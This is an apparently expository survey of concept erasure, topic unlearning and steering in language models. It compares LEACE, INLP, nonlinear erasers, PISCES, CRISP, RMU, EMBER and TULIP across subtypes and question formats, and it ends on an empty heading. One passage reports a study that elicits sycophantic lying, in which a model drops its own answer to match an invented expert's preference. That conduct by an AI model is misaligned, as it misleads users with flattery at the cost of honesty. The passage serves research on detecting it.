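The matrix W rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Q keeps only the part that is correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes at most k − 1 directions, where k is the number of classes. In a test on the language model BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance afterwards.

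The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose one class has the value 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest, and the other class has −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both classes average 0, so the condition holds and logistic regression learns nothing from the value. But predicting the class from the value's sign is right 90% of the time.

The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear probes, later layers, or data with different class averages from the data used for fitting. Even a new sample from the same source will have slightly different averages by chance. Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn information that no linear probe could read at the edited layer into a form that a linear probe can read. Editing every layer helps, but each edit changes the input to later layers, so edits fitted separately on the original model may fail when applied together. Belrose and colleagues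 therefore fit and apply LEACE one layer at a time, from first to last, which they call concept scrubbing.

Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues attribute the older method's larger increase to collateral damage, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

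Their results on biographies suggest that differences can survive within subtypes. After LEACE, logistic regression could predict gender from BERT's representations no better than chance. The gap between a profession classifier's success rates for men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations. One possible reason is that the average representations for men and women were equal over all biographies but not within each profession.

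### Subtypes with different axes or opposite signs

Two invented examples with very small activations show how this can happen. In both, the label y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and each subtype has equal numbers of true and false statements. In the first example, the activations represent the label along one axis for subtype A and along another for subtype B.

| Data used for fitting LEACE | Activations in A | Activations in B |
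|---|---|---|
| None | (y, 0) | (0, y) |
| A only | (0, 0) | (0, y) |
| A and B in equal numbers | (y/2, −y/2) | (−y/2, y/2) |

Fitting LEACE on A deletes the first coordinate. No probe can then predict the label in A, but a probe trained on B is still right every time, because the label in B isn't encoded in that coordinate.

Fitting on both subtypes together doesn't solve the problem. With two classes, LEACE removes only one direction, here the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. This makes the averages for true and false statements equal in the pooled data, as the guarantee requires, but the first coordinate still gives the label within A and gives it with the opposite sign within B. INLP would stop at the same point, because a linear classifier trained on the pooled data could do no better than chance.

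In the second example, both subtypes represent the label on the same axis but with opposite signs, as y in A and −y in B. With equally many inputs from each, the average for true statements is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the average for false statements is also 0. The covariance is zero before any edit, so LEACE changes nothing, even though a probe trained on either subtype alone classifies that subtype perfectly. The result also depends on the mix of subtypes, because if A later makes up 90% of the inputs, a single linear probe for both will be right 90% of the time.

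The remedy in both examples is to compute the difference between the class averages separately for each subtype and remove all of these differences. This deletes both coordinates in the first example and the only coordinate in the second. Training INLP on one subtype at a time has the same effect. However, each subtype can add another direction to remove, and some of those directions may carry other useful information.

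### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied how far real subtypes share their directions. They collected true and false statements in five domains:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (inferences such as "if a = b and b = c, then a = c")
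- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no information about the user. They repeated each question with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a certain answer. If the model abandoned its own answer for the expert's, they counted this as a lie and paired it with a case in which the expert preferred the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

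They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the average activation over the answer's tokens. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying (0.5 is chance). The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A score well below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank true and false statements the wrong way round, which resembles the invented example with opposite signs.

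However, a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed that training on one domain had failed to find. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that two subtypes have nothing in common.

The angle between two probes predicted how well one would work on the other's domain, but only with a suitable measure. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. Ying and colleagues also used a version that gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary:

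cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where a and b are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This explained 98%. A researcher can use it to compare subtypes before fitting an eraser, and a clearly negative value would warn of opposite signs.

The overlap between subtypes can also change with further training. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base 70B model and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. A coverage result for a base model may therefore not hold for the chat model built from it.

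Ying and colleagues developed Stratified INLP to separate general from specific directions. They first ran INLP on all the domains together and removed five general directions. The first of these classified statements with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the domain. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally ran INLP on each domain separately. This last step still found directions that predicted the label well in their own domain, though most were near chance in the others. An eraser that removes only the general directions would leave this domain-specific information in place.

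They also fitted LEACE on one domain at a time and retrained the probes. Probe performance fell to chance on the erased domain, but probes trained on each of the other domains performed as well on those domains as before. This is the same situation as in the invented example with two axes, now in a real model. Someone who erased truth from empirical statements and tested only on empirical statements would report complete success. Some of the retrained probes no longer transferred to certain other domains, which suggests that many directions are shared by several domains but not all. A fitted model of the overlaps assigned most of the information to directions shared by three to six domains, but this result assumes, as a simplification, that the contributions to AUROC add up.

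Finally, they steered Llama-8B along these directions to test whether the model uses them. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they subtracted the log-probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the right answer. Steering along domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 1.05. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are modest and that steering changed the model's confidence more than its answers. They also suspect that the test favoured the domain-specific directions, because most of those came from factual data, while the general direction mixed factual statements with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did worse than the general one.

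The results on readability are therefore stronger than those on use. The study is also limited because a language model wrote most of the statements, its five domains don't cover every kind of truth, and it tested only for linear structure.

### What nonlinear erasure adds

One way to protect against nonlinear probes is to use a kernel, a similarity function that corresponds to a longer list of features computed from the activation, such as all products of two coordinates. The researcher erases the concept linearly in the space of these features, then maps the result back to the original space. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied this method to gender in GloVe vectors. Before erasure, every probe they tried was more than 99% accurate. The table gives the average accuracy after erasure with a polynomial kernel.

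| Probe trained after erasure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Polynomial kernel, same settings | 59% |
| Polynomial kernel, other settings | 98% |
| Gaussian kernel | 96% |
| Laplace kernel | 93% |
| Small neural network | 97% |
| Linear | 55% |
| Sigmoid kernel | 49% |

The erasure worked against the probe it was designed for and failed against most others, including one that differed only in its settings. The neural network scored 97% with every kernel used for erasure. The sigmoid probe's low score is weak evidence that the erasure worked, because it scored 49% in every comparison, even after purely linear erasure.

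Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain the failure in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space stops only probes that are linear in that space, so a different probe can still use nonlinear patterns there. Their method, Obliviator, instead trains a network to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the activation and label are independent. In their tests, the best earlier method left the strongest nonlinear probe 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance.

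Such thorough erasure can also remove a lot of other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations the same in every class, whereas LEACE matches only the averages. They got their best results by running LEACE first. On BERT's representations of biographies, a nonlinear probe's accuracy for gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9% (chance was 53.5%), a removal score of 0.95. But accuracy for profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%, and a stronger version of the method lowered both accuracies to 54.1%.

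Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this loss of information. They train an encoder to produce an erased representation and a decoder to reconstruct the original activation from that representation and the label. A penalty based on HSIC pushes the erased representation towards independence from the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can remove label information and keep everything else. On the same kind of biography data, this left gender accuracy at about 56% and profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator left profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels.

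Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and full independence together remove the concept and preserve all other information. The proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, which is rarely true of gender and profession. It also describes the ideal solution, which training on a finite sample may not reach.

Making the activation fully independent of the label would cover some subtypes that LEACE misses. In the invented example with opposite signs, suppose a second coordinate shows whether an input belongs to A or B. LEACE still changes nothing, but a nonlinear probe can identify the subtype from the second coordinate and then read the label from the first. No probe can do this if the activation is independent of the label, so the label must be unreadable within every subtype that the activation identifies. This guarantee holds only for the mix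 of inputs used for fitting, so it doesn't cover a subtype missing from that mix.

The makeup of the fitting data also affects how much other information survives erasure. Akbari and colleagues erased race labels, which the dataset's creators had inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets. They varied how strongly dialect correlated with whether the tweet was happy or sad. The stronger the correlation, the more information about mood the representations lost for the same degree of erasure.

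### Testing an eraser within each subtype

These results suggest the following procedure for testing an eraser, whether linear or nonlinear:

1. Set one whole subtype aside as reserved, and split the items in the others into a set for fitting the eraser, a set for training probes and a test set.
2. Fit the eraser on all the subtypes that are not reserved. For a linear eraser, remove the difference between the class averages in each subtype as well as in the pooled data.
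3. Freeze the eraser and apply it to every subtype, including the reserved one.
4. Train new probes within each subtype on the erased activations, at least one linear and one neural network, and measure their accuracy on held-out items.
5. Repeat step 4 on the original activations to obtain the baseline, and calculate a removal score for each subtype from the most accurate probe.

The probes have to be trained after the erasure, because a probe trained before it will usually fail once its direction is gone, even if another direction still carries the label. Each subtype also needs its own probe, since a single probe for all of them would miss a direction whose relation to the label has opposite signs in different subtypes. Repeating the test at later layers shows whether the model has made the label readable again.

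A probe can also succeed because of content that merely correlates with the label. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that uses "walk" only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. A probe can then predict grammatical number from the choice of verb even after an eraser has removed the direction for number, and can be stopped only by deleting the verb as well. A test set avoids this problem if it uses each verb equally often in the singular and the plural.

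Even a perfect score shows only that the probes could not detect the concept, so the researcher also has to test the model's answers. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction for verb number in English, and they could use it to control whether a model wrote a singular or plural verb. The same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French.

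## Erasing knowledge from a model: what survives a change of wording or format

A topic such as baseball consists of thousands of facts, so a probe has no single label to predict after an erasure. Researchers instead ask the edited model questions about the topic. The method's settings, such as the strength of the edit, may work only in the question format used to choose them, and separate test questions in the same format would not reveal this. None of the methods below has a proof like LEACE's, so the test questions are the only evidence of what the erasure covers.

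### How four methods remove a topic

Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that plays a large part in recalling facts. It computes numbers a₁, a₂ and so on from its input, then adds Σ aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. The vectors vᵢ are fixed weights, so an edit to them permanently changes what the block can add.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their method PISCES. It edits the vectors vᵢ with an SAE trained on the outputs of the MLP:

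1. Calculate which words each feature makes the model more or less likely to write. Keep the features whose words mostly belong to the topic, and check the selection by hand.
2. Run every vector vᵢ through the SAE's encoder to measure how strongly it contains each chosen feature.
3. Select the vectors in which a chosen feature reaches at least a share τ of its highest value in any vector.
4. In those vectors, set the feature to −μ times its highest value, and use the SAE's decoder to rebuild the vector.

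The negative value makes the model less likely to produce the topic's words, whereas zero would only stop the feature from promoting them. The threshold τ limits the number of edited vectors, because the SAE rebuilds each one imperfectly and the errors add up.

CRISP, from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, finds features by comparing texts about the topic with texts that the model should still handle normally. For each feature, it counts the tokens on which the feature is active in each collection and takes the difference. From the features with the largest differences, it keeps those whose total activation is also much higher on the topic's texts. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce

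α × (activation of the chosen features on the topic's texts) + β × (change in the model's activations on other texts) + γ × (change on a few harmless sentences about the topic).

The last two terms protect other knowledge and fluency. Like feature ablation, CRISP has nothing to suppress where the chosen features are silent.

PISCES left Gemma-2-2B with 14.3% of its original accuracy and Llama-3.1-8B with 7.7% on the open-ended questions used to test the method when it was introduced. Ashuach and colleagues measured knowledge loss with multiple-choice questions, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

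RMU, a widely used fine-tuning method, trains the model to move its activations on texts about the topic being erased towards a random vector, while keeping its activations on neutral texts unchanged. It doesn't use SAE features.

Suslik and colleagues' method, EMBER, edits token embeddings, the tokens' starting vectors. It collects the embeddings of all tokens in 300 Wikipedia sentences about the topic and 300 neutral ones into a matrix, which it approximates as a product, ZY. Each column of Z is a direction, and Y gives the amount of each direction in each token. The method keeps only the largest 1% of the amounts for each direction, so each direction is present in only a small group of tokens, such as "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore".

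EMBER then looks for directions that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the topic's sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model describes each candidate's tokens without being told the topic, and a second prompt asks whether the description fits the topic. Suslik and colleagues separated these steps because a model told that the topic is Harry Potter may link any group of words about magic to it. Finally, the method multiplies the selected directions by a strength δ and subtracts them from the embeddings. It changes the embeddings of at most 86 tokens per topic on Gemma and 174 on Llama. Because it does not change the layers, researchers can combine it with any of the other three methods.

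### Tuning on one format and testing on both

Suslik and colleagues compared these methods on eight topics, including baseball, golf and ancient Rome. They tried 144 combinations of settings per topic and model for PISCES, CRISP and RMU. They chose the best combination using 50 questions on the topic and checks on neighbouring topics, general knowledge and the quality of the model's text. They did this once with multiple-choice questions and once with open questions, then tested both versions in both formats on 50 other questions per topic.

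The table gives the accuracy on the erased topics, where chance is 25% for multiple choice.

| Method | Format used for tuning | Gemma, multiple choice | Gemma, open | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 74.2% | 62.0% | 86.2% | 74.5% |
| PISCES | Multiple choice | 60.5% | 6.5% | 51.5% | 5.3% |
| PISCES | Open | 66.8% | 14.0% | 76.0% | 11.0% |
| CRISP | Multiple choice | 28.7% | 2.5% | 38.3% | 5.5% |
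| CRISP | Open | 58.5% | 7.2% | 61.0% | 13.8% |
| RMU | Multiple choice | 43.2% | 8.2% | 25.2% | 4.8% |
| RMU | Open | 41.5% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 3.5% |

When tuned on multiple-choice questions, PISCES removed most of Gemma's ability to answer open questions, with a removal score of 0.90, but its removal score was only 0.28 on the multiple-choice questions used for tuning. When tuned on open questions, it left about 85% of the above-chance knowledge on multiple choice in Gemma and 83% in Llama.

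CRISP's removal scores can depend heavily on the format of the questions used for tuning. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma's score was 0.92 after tuning on that format but 0.32 after tuning on open questions. Llama's scores were 0.78 and 0.41. A researcher who had tuned and tested CRISP only on open questions would have reported scores of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, and missed most of what the models could still recognise.

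The switch made little difference to RMU. On Llama, RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy to chance with either kind of tuning. On Gemma, it left about a third of the above-chance knowledge in both cases.

These differences are mostly too large to be noise. When Suslik and colleagues repeated part of the experiment five times on a different selection of topics, CRISP's multiple-choice accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, far less than its rises of 30 and 23 points. RMU's changes of one or two points are well within this variation. The repeated runs didn't include PISCES, so its rise of six points on Gemma is less certain than its rise of 24 on Llama.

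### Why tuning carried over in one direction only

Tuning on multiple choice also produced low accuracy on open questions, but tuning on open questions did not produce low accuracy on multiple choice. Suslik and colleagues describe multiple choice as the harder setting for erasure. One reason is that recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

In a hypothetical example, an edited model is asked "Which chess piece can jump over others?" It gives "knight" a probability of 2% and "bishop", "rook" and "queen" 1% each, and spreads the rest over vague or unrelated replies. It will almost never write "knight" when answering freely, but if it has to pick the most probable of the four pieces, it will be correct every time. An edit can therefore remove nearly all correct open-ended answers without changing the model's multiple-choice answers.

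This difference also changes which settings look best during tuning. Suslik and colleagues rank the settings by the harmonic mean of three numbers: the share of the topic's knowledge removed, the share of other knowledge kept, and the quality of the model's text relative to the original. A harmonic mean is low whenever one of its parts is low. Applying the formula to the average test results for PISCES on Gemma gives roughly these scores:

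| Version of PISCES | Score with open questions | Score with multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on open questions | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Tuned on multiple choice | 0.80 | 0.52 |

For open questions, a gentle edit removes most of the answers, and the side effects of a stronger edit outweigh the extra removal. The gentle edit removes so little under multiple choice that a stronger edit is better overall, despite its side effects. That stronger edit also suppresses answers to open questions.

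The damage is visible in the next table, which gives the models' accuracy on open questions about neighbouring topics. The models should still have been able to answer these questions.

| Method | Gemma, tuned on multiple choice | Gemma, tuned on open | Llama, tuned on multiple choice | Llama, tuned on open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80.8% | 80.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| PISCES | 42.0% | 60.2% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
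| CRISP | 33.5% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 61.5% |
| RMU | 36.2% | 55.0% | 39.5% | 57.5% |

When tuned on multiple choice, all three methods reduced the models' open accuracy on neighbouring topics by about half or more. Part of the low open accuracy on the erased topics may therefore reflect a broader loss of the ability to answer open questions. The tuning did not penalise this loss because it also measured neighbouring knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Gemma edited with PISCES still scored 78.8% on those questions, compared with 86.0% for the unedited model.

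A researcher who tunes on multiple choice alone may thus erase the topic broadly but with side effects that don't show up in the tuning questions. Scoring both the topic and its neighbours in both formats during tuning would avoid this. The researcher would then need a third format, such as fill-in questions, as a reserved cell.

### What editing the embeddings adds

On the same eight topics, EMBER on its own removed less than the other three methods on open questions but did comparatively well on multiple choice. After tuning on open questions, it left 50.5% on multiple choice for Gemma and 48.0% for Llama, less than PISCES or CRISP left. After tuning on multiple choice, it still did better than PISCES, though by only one point on Llama.

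Its effect is also less concentrated in one format than PISCES's. When it was tuned on multiple choice, its removal scores across all 18 topics on Gemma were 0.49 for multiple choice and 0.52 for open questions. On Llama they were 0.65 and 0.47, so it removed more of that model's ability to recognise answers than to produce them. Switching the tuning format changed multiple-choice accuracy on the eight topics by only a few points.

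A likely reason is that EMBER changes how the model reads the topic's words. Questions in both formats contain some of these words, and multiple-choice options may contain more. PISCES instead selects features by the words they make the model write. Suppressing those words has less effect when the model only needs to pick an option.

Combining the methods gave the best transfer between formats. When Suslik and colleagues added EMBER to CRISP and tuned on open questions, Gemma's multiple-choice accuracy fell to chance, at 24.8%. Its accuracy on open questions was 5.0% for the erased topics and 69.5% for neighbouring topics. With the same combination, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was 38.2%, a removal score of 0.78. Adding EMBER to PISCES also helped, but multiple-choice accuracy was still 48.0% on Gemma and 44.0% on Llama.

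The addition doesn't always help. With RMU on Llama, again tuned on open questions, it raised accuracy on the erased topics from 24.2% to 30.0% on multiple-choice questions and from 3.5% to 15.2% on open questions.

### Whether recognition counts as failure

Gur-Arieh and colleagues define their goal as a model that can't generate correct information about the topic. By this definition, PISCES succeeded on open questions in both models. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because a method built to suppress generation does badly on multiple choice. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe PISCES as removing conceptual knowledge, and a model that picks the right answer 60% of the time has kept much of that knowledge.

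The purpose of the erasure can determine which standard applies. A publisher that wants a chatbot to stop retelling the plot of a novel cares mainly about what the model writes. A person who wants a model to forget their home town also has reason to care whether it can recognize the right answer, since a user who can guess a few plausible answers can turn an open question into a multiple-choice one.

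An edited model can probably answer some questions without knowing the topic, by ruling out implausible options, but this can't explain most of PISCES's result. After editing with a combination of CRISP and EMBER tuned on multiple choice, the same Gemma model scored 27.5% on the same questions, which is close to chance, and 79.0% on multiple-choice questions about neighbouring topics. It could still handle the format and rule out poor options, so if clues in the options were enough to reach 60%, it should have scored much higher on the erased topics.

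Failing open questions doesn't prove that the facts are gone either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned their edited models on texts about each topic, after removing passages that answered the test questions. On open questions, Gemma returned to 51.5% of its original accuracy and Llama to 65.4%. The texts didn't contain the answers, so the models had probably kept many of them and the edit had only made them harder to use. On Llama, PISCES resisted this recovery much better than the four methods it was compared with. After those edits, Llama returned to at least 93% of its original accuracy.

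The results therefore support the claim that PISCES stops these models from answering most open English questions about the erased topics, but not the claim that it removes the knowledge needed to answer them.

### Fine-tuning and answers the model never saw in training

Erasure methods that don't use interpretability also work better in some formats than in others. Ye and colleagues tested several of these methods on facts about 200 famous people, using four formats: plain questions, sentences with a blank, multiple choice, and questions that the model had to answer one character at a time. They measured how far each method reduced the probability of the correct answer. They also ran the test on other people, whom the model was supposed to remember.

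Three of the methods work very differently. Rejection tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the person. Gradient ascent trains it to be less likely to write ordinary texts about the person. ROCR, which Ye and colleagues developed, edits one MLP so that the model's internal representation of the person turns into that of someone else. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

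| Method and people tested | Question | Fill-in | Multiple choice | One character at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning, people to forget | −58.1% | −34.0% | −5.7% | −19.2% |
| Rejection tuning, other people | −48.1% | −29.1% | −5.3% | −13.9% |
| Gradient ascent, people to forget | −42.5% | −49.0% | −20.0% | −14.6% |
| Gradient ascent, other people | −8.4% | −21.0% | −8.3% | −4.2% |
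| ROCR, people to forget | −71.5% | −59.6% | −24.5% | −28.7% |
| ROCR, other people | −3.5% | −7.8% | −3.1% | −1.8% |

Rejection tuning worked best on questions, the format it was trained on, and less well the more the format differed from questions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model learning when to refuse from the form of the prompt. Supporting this explanation, the method reduced correct answers about other people almost as much, so most of the 58% seems to come from a general tendency to refuse questions.

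Gradient ascent did about equally well on questions and fill-in sentences, because it doesn't train on any particular task. According to Ye and colleagues, it was weak on multiple choice because the training texts never use a letter to stand for the answer, so training doesn't suppress the answer letters.

The character-by-character format tests this explanation more directly, because it gives the model no options to recognise. To give Stephen King's year of birth, the model has to write "1", "9", "4" and "7" as separate tokens, which differ from the tokens that training suppressed. In this format, gradient ascent reduced the probability of the correct answer by only 14.6%, a third of its effect on plain questions. It reduced the probability by 54.8% on another model, Mistral-7B, but the probability of correct answers about other people also fell by 41.5%, so much of the effect was general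 damage.

The multiple-choice percentages understate the reduction because they aren't corrected for guessing. If the questions had four options, gradient ascent removed about 31% of the above-chance probability and rejection tuning about 9%. The gap between formats remains, but for gradient ascent it is narrower than in the raw figures. Lowering the probability of the correct answer also doesn't always change the model's choice, because that answer may still be the most likely.

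ROCR had the largest effect in every format on Llama and did little harm to knowledge of other people. It relies on the idea that the person being asked about stays the same however someone phrases the question. Even so, its effect on multiple-choice questions was about a third of its effect on plain questions. Changing how a model represents a topic seems to help erasure work in new formats, as it did for EMBER, but it doesn't make the effect equal in every format.

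### Rephrased questions

Rephrasing a question is a smaller change than switching the format, because the model still has to produce the same words. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) report an erasure that held up well under rephrasing. They taught Llama-3.1-8B the facts in TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove 5% of them. Because the facts were invented, Kim and colleagues could also train a reference model that had never seen the ones they tried to remove.

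Their method builds on an experiment in which they copied an activation from the trained model into the reference model. The reference model alone predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, because many tokens follow from the question or from the words before them. Copying an activation at a late enough layer raised this to 100%. The earliest layer at which this worked varied widely between inputs, so an edit at one fixed layer would suit some facts better than others.

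TULIP therefore chooses a layer for each answer token. It applies the model's final output step to the activation at every layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. It then picks the first layer from which the answer remains the top prediction, and trains the model so that the activation at this layer has no component along the answer's output vector. A second loss term keeps the activations on other data close to their original values.

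Kim and colleagues compared the edited and reference models with a statistical test on how much more likely each is to give correct answers than wrong ones. They call the test's p-value "forget quality". A value near 0 means the models clearly differ, and a high value means the test found no difference.

| Method | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| LUNAR, which steers activations towards refusal | 0.54 | 0.34 |
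| NPO, which makes the original answers less likely | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 |

TULIP's edited model remained hard to distinguish from the reference model after rephrasing. The p-value for this comparison depends on the number of questions and doesn't measure the share of knowledge removed. The fall in p-value from 0.89 to 0.81 is too small to interpret, because the values varied by about 0.13 between runs. NPO's average of 0.06 is just above the usual threshold for a significant difference, so the test is only weak evidence that NPO failed on the new wordings.

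In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained TULIP on documents and tested it with independently written four-option questions. The removal scores were about 0.90 in one field and 0.70 in the other, so the effect largely carried over to the new format. The effect was more sensitive to compression of the model. When they stored the weights with 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, forget quality on TOFU fell to 0.30. Anyone planning to release a compressed model should therefore run the whole test set on the compressed version.

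### Other languages and indirect descriptions

Suslik and colleagues varied the format of their questions but asked all of them in English. They state that EMBER would not suppress a topic when a prompt refers to it with tokens from another language, because the method edits only English tokens. They suggest adding Wikipedia pages in other languages when selecting the tokens to edit.

This limit may affect subtypes differently. In the invented chess example, an EMBER edit for English would change tokens such as "bishop" and "Fischer", but only "Fischer" also appears in Swahili questions. In Swahili, the erasure could then cover questions about people but not questions about rules, and a test set with only one of these subtypes would not reveal the difference.

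An English prompt can also avoid the edited words by describing something without naming it. Work on image generators shows that this can matter. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) erased 79 everyday objects, such as dogs and bicycles, and then asked for them by name, synonym or description. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail.

When the prompt named the object, the erasure method MACE kept it out of 98.6% of images and ESD kept it out of 89.7%. When the prompt gave a long description instead, these figures fell to 70.5% and 61.7%. The unedited model drew the object in 94.3% of images from its name and 76.8% from a long description. Compared with these baselines, MACE reduced the object's appearances by 99% for names and 62% for long descriptions, and ESD by 89% and 50%. A third method, UCE, did worst with names and best with long descriptions,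 so a test with names alone would have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

In the same benchmark, methods that erased celebrities kept the person out of nearly all images generated from descriptions. This is weak evidence that the erasure extends to descriptions, because the unedited generator already failed to draw the right person from a long description 92.5% of the time.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *OPSD-Erase* that the erasure of unsafe imagery from image generators also remained effective when the wording of the prompts changed. These generators turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Zheng and colleagues let the edited model generate images during training. At each intermediate stage it reaches, they train it to respond to a prompt for the erased concept as the original model would respond to a harmless one.

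## Steering: inputs and subtypes that do not follow the vector

When feature ablation or knowledge erasure misses an input, the model usually responds to it as it did before. Steering adds a vector to the activations on every input, so it can also shift the model's behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. An average over the test set can hide these reversals, so researchers measure the effect on each input separately.

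### The effect on a single input

Most steering vectors come from pairs of texts that differ in whether they show the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example for a preference for immediate rewards. A prompt offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher appends "B" to one copy of the prompt and "A" to another, runs the model on both, and records the activation at the appended letter. If aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two activations for prompt i, the steering vector is their average difference over N prompts:

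v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

The immediate reward is option A in some prompts and option B in others, so that the vector doesn't simply point from one letter to the other.

To test the vector, the researcher gives the model a new prompt without an appended letter and reads its logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. The model's leaning towards the behaviour is

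m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer),

and the effect of steering on this input is

Δm = m with steering − m without steering.

Suppose m rises from −2 to −0.6. The effect, Δm, is +1.4, which multiplies the odds of the immediate reward by e^1.4 ≈ 4. The model's answer is still to wait, because m is below zero. If Δm is negative, the vector has moved m opposite to the intended direction, and the input is anti-steerable. A count of anti-steerable inputs treats a shift of −0.01 the same as a shift of −2, and many of these shifts don't change the model's answer, so it helps to also report the size of the negative effects and the number of changed answers.

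### Variation within datasets and the answer label

Early work on steering mostly reported averages over a dataset. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs instead. They used two older chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, and 40 datasets of two-option questions, with each dataset covering one behaviour. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m against strength. The slope is the steerability, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

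Steerability varied widely between inputs in every dataset, and some inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that their steerability was negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. The values usually clustered around one peak in datasets where steering worked well, but often formed two clusters where it worked badly, as in the dataset on immediate rewards. In some cases, one of the two clusters was negative.

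Two clusters suggest that a dataset mixes two kinds of input. Tan and colleagues found that the kinds often differed only in the label of the answer. Although they had balanced the labels when building the vectors, the models were easier to steer when the target answer had a particular letter, such as B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness. With yes/no answers, steering generally worked better towards "Yes". In some datasets, these labels explained much of the variation in how well steering worked across inputs, but in others most of it was unexplained.

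Balanced data can hide this bias. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.5 through the behaviour itself and also pushes the model towards the letter B by 0.8. The effect is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 when B is the wanted answer and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 when A is. In a balanced test set, the average is 0.5, yet half of the inputs are anti-steerable. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter doesn't help, because the same correction applies with and without steering and cancels out of Δm. The researcher has to report the effect separately for each letter.

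Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding instructions to the system or user message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. To measure transfer, they divided the effect of the original vector in the new setting by the effect of a vector built there:

relative steerability = effect of the transferred vector / effect of the setting's own vector.

Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting were mostly still easy to steer in the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, though this correlation was weak. A vector built on prompts where the model already shows a behaviour may therefore have less effect on prompts where the model rarely shows it, which is where steering is most needed.

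### Seven ways of building a vector

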